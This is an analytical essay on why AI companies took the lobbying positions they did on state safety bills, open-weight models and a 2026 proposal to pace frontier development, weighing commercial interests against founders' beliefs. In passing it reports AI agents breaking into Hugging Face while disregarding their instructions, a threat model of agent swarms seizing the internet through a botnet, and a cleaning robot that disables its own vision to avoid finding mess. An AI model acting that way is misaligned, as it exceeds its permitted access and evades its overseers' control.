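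Opposition also came from businesses that developed no models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the bill's requirements premature in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) and said they would duplicate federal work. It would probably have made similar objections to many state laws on new technology.

### Two camps in December 2023

Companies had divided more clearly eight months earlier. On 5 December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Its founding members included Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and several universities and startups. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) contrasts the alliance with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had formed that summer.

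Each camp could accuse the other of arguing from self-interest. Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs, called raising fears about open-source AI a "classic regulatory capture approach" and compared it to Microsoft's old opposition to free programs that competed with Windows. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already admitted in April that there were commercial incentives against open source. He added that a future system might be too dangerous to publish, for example if it could set up its own biological laboratory.

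The open and closed camps overlapped more than their press releases suggested. Microsoft had been offering Llama 2 to its cloud customers since July 2023, so it was already earning money from Meta's open weights when it appeared in the closed camp. In May 2024, Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, which works mainly on safety research and didn't require members to oppose open weights.

The difficulty of complying with rules after release also doesn't easily explain the AI Alliance. Its members include Dell, which sells servers, and AMD, which sells chips. Neither had an important model of its own to protect, so they must have had another reason to care about open models.

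### Why a chipmaker wants models to be free

A company gains when the things its customers need alongside its product become cheaper. The programmer Joel Spolsky made this argument about software in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*. IBM was then paying programmers to work on free software while building up a consulting business. Spolsky pointed out that customers who spend less on software have more left for consultants.

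Invented figures can illustrate the effect in AI. Suppose each task a business gives to AI needs $3 of computing, including $1 of profit for the computing supplier. The developer of a closed model charges another $5 per task. Businesses would buy 100 million tasks if the total price were zero, and they buy 10 million fewer for each dollar it rises. Then an open-weight model of equal quality appears, which anyone can use without paying a fee.

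| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a task | $8 | $3 |
| Tasks sold | 20 million | 70 million |
| Fees for the model | $100 million | $0 |
| Profit on computing | $20 million | $70 million |

A company that only supplies computing gains $50 million, while one that only sells the model loses $100 million. A company that does both gains only if its share of the computing profit is more than twice its share of the model fees. With 30% of the computing profit and 10% of the model fees, it would gain $15 million and lose $10 million, a net gain of $5 million. With 15% and 20%, it would have a net loss of $12.5 million.

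This explains how a company could keep its own weights private and still defend open models. It is also more specific than the simple business-model explanation, because it predicts that companies will defend open models if they earn much more from complements than from selling access to models, whether or not they release their own weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

Three years after the Frontier Model Forum began, the companies had to choose sides again after Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3. The open-weight model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions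 on Chinese companies that did this, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that closed-model companies stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. But an OpenAI spokesperson said in the same article that progress by Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness", and called for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly. The company hadn't said how open models would fit into that framework.

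Defenders of open weights organised quickly. On 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to the Trump administration to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. They argued that cutting off foreign models would weaken American startups and leave a few large companies with a monopoly. Two days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published the open letter with 25 signatories.

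The Peak, a business newsletter, described the dispute as OpenAI and Anthropic against the heads of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Alphabet, Google's parent company. This described the lobbying well but left out that OpenAI had signed the letter. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* had reported the signature the day after the letter appeared. By 3 August Microsoft had counted more than 270 signatories.

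| Company | What it sells besides its own models | Signed the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | First day |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and office software | First day |
| Meta | Advertising | First day |
| IBM | Consulting and cloud computing | First day |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Within days |
| Amazon | Cloud computing and retail | By 3 August |
| OpenAI | Little | Within days |
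| Anthropic | Little | No |

Income from complements predicts seven of the eight answers. It fails for OpenAI, which it predicted would decline to sign, as Anthropic did. But a forecast that everyone would sign would also have got seven right, missing only Anthropic, so this result is weak evidence for the complements account. The first day's signatures are better evidence, because companies that signed later may have wanted to avoid being the last holdouts. Constantin observed that day that the three biggest missing names, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. The complements account fits the first-day pattern well except for Google's hesitation, which makes sense if Google earns enough from its own models to have conflicting interests.

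The rest of the list supports this account. The signatories included AMD and Intel, which sell chips, and CoreWeave and DigitalOcean, which rent out computing power. Many others, such as DoorDash, Spotify, Uber and Siemens, mainly buy AI to use in their own products. All of them gain when models become cheaper. Apple and Oracle didn't sign, although both sell products that complement cheap models. Oracle has a very large contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, so it may have more to lose than other cloud companies if customers leave OpenAI.

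Microsoft is the hardest large company to explain this way. It was already a cloud company when it sided with the closed camp in 2023, yet it was one of the first to sign in 2026. In the example's terms, it might have had a larger share of the model fees in 2023, when its business depended more on OpenAI's success. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Microsoft has since cut its internal use of Anthropic's Claude in favour of its own models to save money. This explanation is plausible, but we could probably find some change in Microsoft's income to match any stance it took. Its position in 2023 was also less clearly against open models than its membership of the Forum suggested.

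### How much business was at stake?

The closed-model companies had growing commercial reasons to worry about open-weight models. In a September 2026 Enterprise Technology Research survey of 200 companies, cited by Bloomberg Opinion, open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens businesses used, up from 23% a year earlier. Respondents expected the share to reach 41% within 12 months.

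Open-weight models' one-third share of tokens represents a much smaller share of spending, only about 5% if they cost a tenth as much per token as closed models. The larger threat to OpenAI and Anthropic is that they may have to cut prices to keep customers. Cloud companies can profit from either kind of model, but Bloomberg Opinion warns that cheaper models would squeeze their margins too, and notes that these companies have invested billions of dollars in frontier developers.

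OpenAI and Google had little to lose by signing the letter. It opposed a prohibition and "premature restrictions", and asked the government to help startups and researchers obtain computing power. It didn't oppose compulsory tests for every powerful model, so OpenAI could sign it and still ask Congress for mandatory rules in September. But the letter also warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, so OpenAI and Google were endorsing criticism of their own main products.

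Amodei agreed with much of the letter but refused to sign it. He objected to its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and doubted that broad access would help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He acknowledged that banning Chinese open-weight models would protect American companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His refusal suited Anthropic's business, but he had expressed the same fears long before Kimi K3, so it is unclear from the refusal whether commercial interest or those fears mattered more.

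His alternative, compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, formally treats open and closed models the same but could be much harder on open ones. If a closed model fails a test, its developer may be able to add filters and pass. Users can remove filters from an open-weight model, so its developer might have to keep the weights private. Someone worried about biological attacks would want such a model withheld even without a commercial interest, but withholding it would also reduce competition for a closed-model company.

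### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia has the clearest commercial interest of all the signatories. Shepard (2026) pointed out that open-weight models could increase the use of AI around the world and so raise sales of Nvidia's chips. Huang wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, and both kinds run on chips that Nvidia sells. Open models may be especially good for Nvidia because they spread demand across many buyers, such as hospitals, that are unlikely to design their own chips as Google does.

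But cheap models don't necessarily increase chip sales. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Nvidia gains only if lower prices increase the use of AI enough to offset the computing saved on each task. In the example above, the number of tasks rose from 20 million to 70 million, so suppliers would still have sold more computing if each task had needed half as much. With a smaller rise, they could have sold less.

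Amodei's proposal to stop selling powerful chips to China would also have hurt Nvidia directly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, the US government at the time allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25% surcharge, and some had shipped that month. A senior Commerce Department official called the quantity trivial, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. But a company that hopes to sell more chips to China has a strong reason to prefer debating openness to debating exports. Lichtenberg (2026) found Huang's view of Chinese open models closer to Beijing's than to the more hawkish position of OpenAI and Anthropic.

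None of this makes the letter's arguments wrong. Researchers who don't sell chips also value open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But Nvidia's interest explains why a chipmaker led the campaign, while the burden that safety duties place on open-weight developers does not.

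### Did Meta's stance change when it closed a model?

Meta offers a better test than comparisons between companies because it changed its approach to releasing weights while Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge and advertising remained its main business. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg explained why it was publishing the weights in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta could give models away without hurting its revenue because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". He wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. He also expected improvements from other companies building on Llama to make it better and cheaper for Meta to use.

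Zuckerberg also defended open models on safety grounds, arguing that more people can examine them for faults and that large institutions with more computing power should be able to counter attackers who use the same models. But his commercial argument was unusually frank, and it matches the complements account almost exactly. Meta's main products are social networks and the advertising on them, so free models could help it as cheap software helped IBM's consultants.

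In July 2025, however, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source as AI became more powerful. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama models, and withheld the weights. It published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. Between those dates Meta's newest model was closed, but people could still download and run its earlier Llama models.

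Meta's opposition to restraint showed little sign of weakening during those four months, as it should have if Meta opposed restraint mainly because open-weight developers can't meet certain duties. Its trade association fought the Illinois bill in 2026, and Meta signed Huang's letter on the first day, more than two weeks before it released Muse Glimmer. When the model came out, Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

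Four months is a short time, and Meta presumably knew all along that it would publish weights again and still wanted to keep its options open. Meta's response to laws it could easily obey is stronger evidence against the simple explanation. In 2025 it supported preempting state rules, including those like SB 53, which put no special burden on open weights. Its release policy might explain why it disliked SB 1047's rules on modified copies, but not why it also resisted requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports.

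The complements account explains Meta's record better, because Meta earned its money from advertising throughout and so had reason to keep other companies' models cheap even when it closed its own. But because that incentive never changed, the account is hard to test on Meta. A general dislike of regulation would have produced the same record.

Meta's release policy may have depended on its position relative to competitors. A trailing developer can publish weights to win users and undercut the leaders' prices without giving away the best model available. A company that expects to take the lead has more to lose by publishing. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights fits this pattern, but safety concerns could also explain it, and Meta hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

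### Two API sellers and one Massachusetts bill

OpenAI moved toward open release in August 2025, when it published two open-weight models. Five months earlier it had asked for voluntary federal testing, and a year after the release it asked for mandatory rules. If publishing weights made developers oppose testing, OpenAI's support should have weakened instead. This is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI still earned its money from closed models, and the open models were less capable than its best.

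The release may have affected what OpenAI said about open models. OpenAI had models of its own to defend when it signed Huang's letter, and it later told Congress that new rules should not restrict them. But it could also have taken that position to avoid conflict with Nvidia and Microsoft, which it depended on for chips and computing power.

A frontier safety bill in Massachusetts allows a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic both earned nearly all their money by selling access to closed models. According to Axios, Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, required public reports of the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. A few weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these provisions. Neither version threatened the business of selling model access,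 yet Anthropic was willing to accept considerably more supervision than OpenAI.

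## Do founders' beliefs about risk explain what interests do not?

The Massachusetts bill divided two companies with similar market positions and the same business model, so something else must explain the difference. Perhaps their leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is. The best evidence of their views is what they wrote before they had products to sell.

### Before there was a product to protect

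In early 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and OpenAI didn't exist yet. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine might wipe people out without hating them, by using the resources they depend on while pursuing some other goal.

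In a second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked all governments to regulate the development of such systems. He wanted a new agency to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, the rules could confine development to computers with no network connection, require a person to approve each step of self-improving software, and send parts of the code to outside reviewers. He also dismissed the fear that regulation would let another country develop them first, because "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome America's head start. Ten years later, his company argued that state laws could help China overtake America, though by then the head start had shrunk.

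Altman's support for AI regulation was not especially brave. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) treated him as a latecomer to a fashionable cause. He also hoped that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", and nine months later he co-founded an AI laboratory, which he presumably counted among the good guys.

Altman thanked several people, "especially Dario" Amodei, for reading drafts of the posts. Amodei's own best-known early work is much calmer. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that AI was likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial" and that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. They preferred to study accidents, meaning harm that a system causes because its designers gave it the wrong goal or trained it carelessly. Their example was a cleaning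 robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. They proposed experiments to study these problems but did not propose any laws.

From these texts alone, we would expect Altman's company to ask for more regulation than Amodei's. The comparison is a little unfair, because a blog post can be more alarming than a research paper with six authors. But it is hard to find a difference between the two men in 2015 and 2016 that would predict what their companies did later.

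Altman's fears were also a reason to publish model weights, a policy that OpenAI later dropped. In an interview around the time of OpenAI's launch, republished in part by the Future of Life Institute, he argued that if many people had AIs, they would restrain the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than any other. OpenAI came to keep its best models private and said safety was one of the reasons.

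Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, was more measured. He set up an ethics board inside Google, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. In 2015 he said in the BBC's *Google’s Demis Hassabis* that AI, like any powerful new technology, "could do harm" if people used it irresponsibly. But he also said that any technology worth worrying about was "many, many decades away", according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. His co-founder Shane Legg was gloomier. He said in a 2011 interview, quoted in International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, that he thought human extinction would probably occur and that technology would likely play a part.

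Yann LeCun, whom Facebook hired in 2013 to lead its AI research, has long thought such fears are misplaced. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, and that a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. Mark Zuckerberg had called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017. Meta didn't release its first Llama model until 2023, so neither man invented this view to defend open weights.

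### Who signed the extinction statement?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Neither did Musk, who had signed the pause letter two months earlier. Not every signatory expected the worst. Hassabis signed while saying he was not in the "pessimistic" camp (Milmo 2023, *Hope or horror?*).

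If beliefs determine a company's stance, the signatories' companies should have backed SB 1047 a year later.

| Leader and company | Early recorded view | Extinction statement | Stance on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Probably the greatest threat to humanity; governments should regulate | Signed | Against |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Practical accidents need research | Signed | Cautiously for, after amendments |
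| Hassabis, Google | Could do harm, but decades away | Signed | Against |
| Musk, xAI | Public warnings since about 2014 | Did not sign | For |
| LeCun, Meta | Machines have no wish to dominate | Did not sign | Against |

Signatures correctly classify only two of the five cases, Anthropic and Meta. Assuming that every company opposes every rule gets three right. Counting Musk as worried, although he did not sign, also brings the signature total to three. Signing the statement required no sacrifice and committed nobody to any particular law, so it may be weak evidence of what the signatories would accept.

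Google may be on the side of the table that Hassabis's beliefs wouldn't predict because he doesn't run the company. By 2026 Google had agreed to broad use of its models by the US military, even though Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that this wouldn't happen. That summer he proposed an American standards body for frontier developers, modelled on the one that polices stockbrokers, while Google continued to resist state safety bills. The two positions aren't quite contradictory, since someone could want federal standards first and state tests later. But Hassabis couldn't hold Google to a condition of the sale, so his views on risk are unlikely to decide its lobbying.

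That excuse isn't available for OpenAI, where Altman has been in charge throughout apart from a few days in November 2023.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed

The two companies are the best match available, and both had chief executives who signed the 2023 statement.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Opposed it | Thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
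| SB 53, 2025 | Urged California not to add its own rules | Endorsed it |
| Illinois liability bills, April 2026 | Backed a limit on developers' liability | Backed an opposing bill |
| Illinois SB 315, May 2026 | Testified for it | Testified for it |
| Massachusetts, July 2026 | Endorsed a version without independent tests | Endorsed a version with tests every six months |

The least known of these disputes is over liability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for certain disasters, including ones that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic builds the same sort of models and could have had the same protection, but it supported a competing bill. A company that cared only about its costs would have been glad to let OpenAI lobby for SB 3444. Anthropic's choice is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because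 SB 3444 had little chance of passing, so Anthropic gave up little protection.

A month later the companies were on the same side. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that both testified for Illinois's SB 315 and that OpenAI presented it as a step towards a national standard. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, said the requirements mirrored tests that leading developers already did voluntarily, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. The article suggested that small companies may find it harder to meet rules that large ones meet easily. But the bill's revenue threshold spares small developers, and Fernandez's remark suggests a simpler explanation for the agreement, that neither company expected to have to change much.

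On 23 July the Massachusetts Senate passed new AI rules as part of a $575 million package for housing, research and business (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). The rules were stricter than the version Anthropic had endorsed. Outside organisations would assess each leading developer's models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and publish their findings, but the state couldn't use those findings to halt development (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). In Illinois, by contrast, an auditor checks once a year whether a developer has followed its own safety rules.

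Anthropic called the Massachusetts text "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers the lawmakers feared. In August it wrote to ask the legislators to copy Illinois, according to Drecksler (2026), and later said that independent assessments should be a federal matter. Google objected that nobody had yet agreed on standards for such tests.

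Other lobby groups took familiar positions. CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, wrote on 1 July to oppose the frontier AI section of the package. Safety groups sided with Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In early September, the Senate's language was still subject to negotiation with the state House.

The price of the reviews can't explain the disagreement, because both companies could easily pay it. At $2 million each, the middle price assumed earlier for an Illinois audit, three reviews a year would cost $6 million. The more serious burden is that outsiders would judge the models by their own criteria and publish the result, perhaps just before a release. The two companies could agree on a law that checks whether a developer keeps its word, but not on one that lets someone else decide what is dangerous. SB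 1047 had raised the same issue, since a court could have decided whether a developer took reasonable care. SB 53 doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI didn't endorse it even though it asked for little more than OpenAI was already doing.

### Money on both sides of the midterms

Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 congressional elections. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million. Anthropic backed Public First Action, which has raised nearly $50 million towards a goal of $75 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, and reports of $40 million refer to the company's total commitment. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

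By October, Public First Action had spent about $23 million on primary elections. More than half went to support Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and $3.5 million went to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic said that its February donation could not pay for election advertisements, so other donors may have covered much of this spending. The spending therefore does not establish that Anthropic was rewarding legislators for laws it liked.

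The two groups are not equally good evidence about the matched pair, because Anthropic's donation was a company decision, while Brockman's money is his own and OpenAI says it funds no such group. Brockman's gift is better evidence of a founder's beliefs, and it counts against the view that those beliefs are stable. In May 2023 he, Altman and Ilya Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that suggested an international authority with the power to inspect developers and require audits. Two years later he helped launch a group that opposes compulsory testing. He could reply that the 2023 post was about future systems and asked governments to leave less capable ones alone, though that reply gets harder to defend as models improve.

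### Belief, staff, customers or brand?

Different beliefs would explain the split between the two companies, but so would several other differences. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's commentary, describes the split as "rational bets from different market positions", made by reasonable people at both firms.

Customers are one possible difference. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while OpenAI also has an enormous consumer audience for ChatGPT. A bank that has to justify its choice of model to its regulator may value an outside evaluation, but someone using ChatGPT to plan a holiday won't care. Public evaluations might therefore help Anthropic's sales but do little for OpenAI's. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that any customer chose a model because of a Massachusetts bill, and it is hard to believe that many did.

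A stronger alternative to the belief explanation is that Anthropic is protecting its brand. It presents itself as the careful AI company, so it has to keep some distance from competitors that start to sound careful too. In May 2026 OpenAI backed the Illinois law. In June Amodei called for compulsory testing, and by July Anthropic was supporting a stricter bill than OpenAI would accept. A company protecting its image would behave this way, but so would one whose leaders had just become more worried, and the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

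Private conduct is better evidence of whether belief or brand explains a company's position, because brand gives it no reason to be strict in private. The federal draft that Anthropic quietly circulated in October 2026 was weaker than its public position, which counts in favour of brand. But its reputation for strictness has also hurt the company. The White House's adviser on AI publicly accused it of scaring people for profit, and a supplier that wants government contracts has no commercial reason to invite that accusation.

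Staff may matter more than either founders' beliefs or business interests. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI, and the company has since attracted researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously. If it had opposed SB 1047 outright, some of them might have left, and experienced AI researchers are very hard to replace. Employees' beliefs therefore become a commercial interest of the company, even if its chief executive shares none of them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, may also give its leaders more room to accept a costly rule.

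The founders' departure from OpenAI is also the best reason to think that beliefs do differ. Altman and Amodei sounded alike in 2015, but by the end of 2020 Amodei and a group of colleagues had decided to leave Altman's company. They say disagreement about safety was part of the reason. Ambition and personal quarrels may also have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

### The case against Anthropic's sincerity

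Anthropic has made several decisions that one might not expect from a company worried about AI risk. It declined to support SB 1047 until lawmakers had weakened it, and the changes it requested lightened the duties for everyone, including itself, which suggests it wanted to save money.

Amodei's explanation is that a bad law can be worse than none. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls "mixed feelings" about the bill and says he had seen the problem in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, a company is likely to spend 95% of its effort on those that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest dangers aren't on the list. A legislature also takes much longer to rewrite a law than a company takes to rewrite a voluntary policy. Someone who feared AI might well think this, but someone who simply disliked regulation could give the same explanation.

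He had also rejected a pause. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that stopping AI development or slowing it substantially was untenable, because other companies would carry on if one stopped, and authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies did. He didn't publicly back a slowdown until September.

The strongest evidence against founders' beliefs as an explanation is a change in Anthropic's policy on pausing development. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. The version of the policy in force from 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a promise is easy to make while dangerous models are years away and becomes hard to keep only when they are close, which is when Anthropic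 withdrew it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, so on this point Anthropic behaved much like companies whose leaders sound less worried.

Twelve days before the new policy took effect, Anthropic had announced its $20 million for Public First Action. It was funding a campaign to bind every leading developer while giving up its promise to bind itself. The slowdown example predicts this apparent hypocrisy from any leader, worried or not, and the new condition about a lead matches the model of the AI race. So the change doesn't show that Amodei's fears are insincere, only that they weren't strong enough to make Anthropic keep a unilateral promise once keeping it might mean losing the race.

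### Why Amodei moved from disclosure to testing

By June 2026 Amodei was asking for much stronger rules than those he had hesitated over in 2024. He justifies them in his essay by comparing frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass tests before anyone may fly them.

The change follows from his view of timing. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Disclosure rules suited that stage because they would produce the evidence for better laws later. In his view, Claude Mythos Preview then proved that AI models had become a matter of national security, because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. He expects biological risks to follow. He also thinks the best models may later resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes and need even tougher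 rules, but he doesn't want to legislate for that yet.

This account is coherent and makes the reservations of 2024 and the demands of 2026 look like the same policy applied at different times. But Amodei wrote it afterwards, when he had an obvious reason to make his record look consistent. By then the proposal would also have suited Anthropic commercially, as testing rules can suit any market leader.

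However, the model that frightened him, Mythos, was Anthropic's own. A power to block dangerous releases would have applied to Mythos before almost anything a competitor had built, and a company mainly interested in holding others back would be unlikely to choose its best product as the main example of the danger. Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public and lost some sales by doing so.

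The rest of the essay suggests that he is less enthusiastic about regulation in general. He thinks drug regulators are too slow for the medicines that AI will help to discover, and wants them to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments. This fits a belief that AI is unusually dangerous and most other technology is not. It also fits his interests, since faster drug approval would make AI models that design drugs more valuable. He also suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for income support if AI permanently destroys many jobs. Anthropic would presumably be one of those companies, but nobody has drafted such a tax, so it does not yet cost Anthropic anything.

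### What 1,171 employees agreed on

In July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were endorsing different bills in Massachusetts, employees of competing AI companies were signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter about tools for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei and Altman didn't publicly back pacing until about two months later.

The letter makes it harder to explain Anthropic's stance by its staff alone. Worried people evidently work at several frontier companies, and if employing them were enough to determine policy, those companies would have behaved more alike that summer. The number and seniority of worried staff may still matter, since a few hundred are easier to ignore in a company of Google's size than in a younger one whose founders agree with them.

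The letter also shows that employees will take a position before their employers do, which is some evidence of belief. Many AI researchers hold shares in the company they work for, so they would lose money if slower progress reduced its value. But the letter asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone, and both companies in the slowdown example gain from that, so an employee with shares could want it for the same financial reason as the chief executive. Signing was also a small act, since it didn't oblige anyone to resign or even to stop working on the next model.

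The order of events is consistent with the staff having changed their leaders' minds. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, and the break-in alone might have persuaded even a chief executive who ignored his employees.

### Can an interest produce a belief?

Interests can also shape beliefs, although the comparison so far has treated the two as separate causes. People easily believe what suits them, usually without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Unlike liars, they are sincere, and they still need arguments they find respectable, which limits what they can come to believe.

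An experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues in the 1990s shows that just knowing which side they are on can change how people read evidence. Pairs of people read the evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, guessed what the judge had awarded, and tried to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When they learned their roles only after reading the evidence, 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% when they knew their roles beforehand. Both groups had the same documents and the same money at stake.

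AI executives have known their roles for years and have a lot at stake when they read the evidence about AI. Altman's 2015 posts are valuable because he wrote them before he had a role, or at least his current one. The same is roughly true of LeCun's scepticism, which he expressed before Meta had open-weight models to defend. Hinton and Bengio both signed the extinction statement. Hinton left Google that same month, saying he wanted to speak freely, and Bengio was a university professor. Their signatures show that people can fear extinction without having a product that benefits from the fear, but not whether Altman or Amodei would still have feared it in another job.

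If interests shape beliefs, founders should keep the beliefs that help their company as it grows and drop those that hurt it. OpenAI's record partly fits. Its belief that a little regulation wouldn't end America's lead faded once regulation might have hurt the company, but OpenAI then asked for mandatory rules in September 2026, which is hard to call convenient. Anthropic's record fits rather well. Its founders believe that safety depends on careful people building the most capable models, which justifies work that would also make them rich. They have kept their public alarm, which suits the brand, and dropped the promise to stop even if competitors didn't, which might have lost them the race. The main exception is Massachusetts, where Anthropic asked for more frequent scrutiny of its own models than any state had yet required, when it could have settled for the Illinois audit as OpenAI did.

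## Who accepted a slowdown in 2026, and what did it cost them?

The Massachusetts bill divided two companies, but a September 2026 proposal to slow AI development divided most of the industry within days. Executives responded to it just after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since the proposal and the events were the same for all of them, the differences between their answers should reflect something about the companies or the people who run them.

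### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He argued that a more capable swarm of agents that disregarded its instructions just as much could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

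His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes work with embedded supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

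Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

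This is a good reason to have ignored the 2023 letter, but it doesn't explain why he called a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026. His reason then was that others would carry on. They could still have done so in September, and his second and third steps are meant to stop them, not evidence that they had become more willing to stop. The main change was in his estimate of the danger.

He also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If he is right, a company gives up very little by agreeing to it, as in the earlier example of two leaders who both gain by slowing together. A company's support for the plan is therefore weak evidence that it is concerned about safety, and what it did alone is better evidence.

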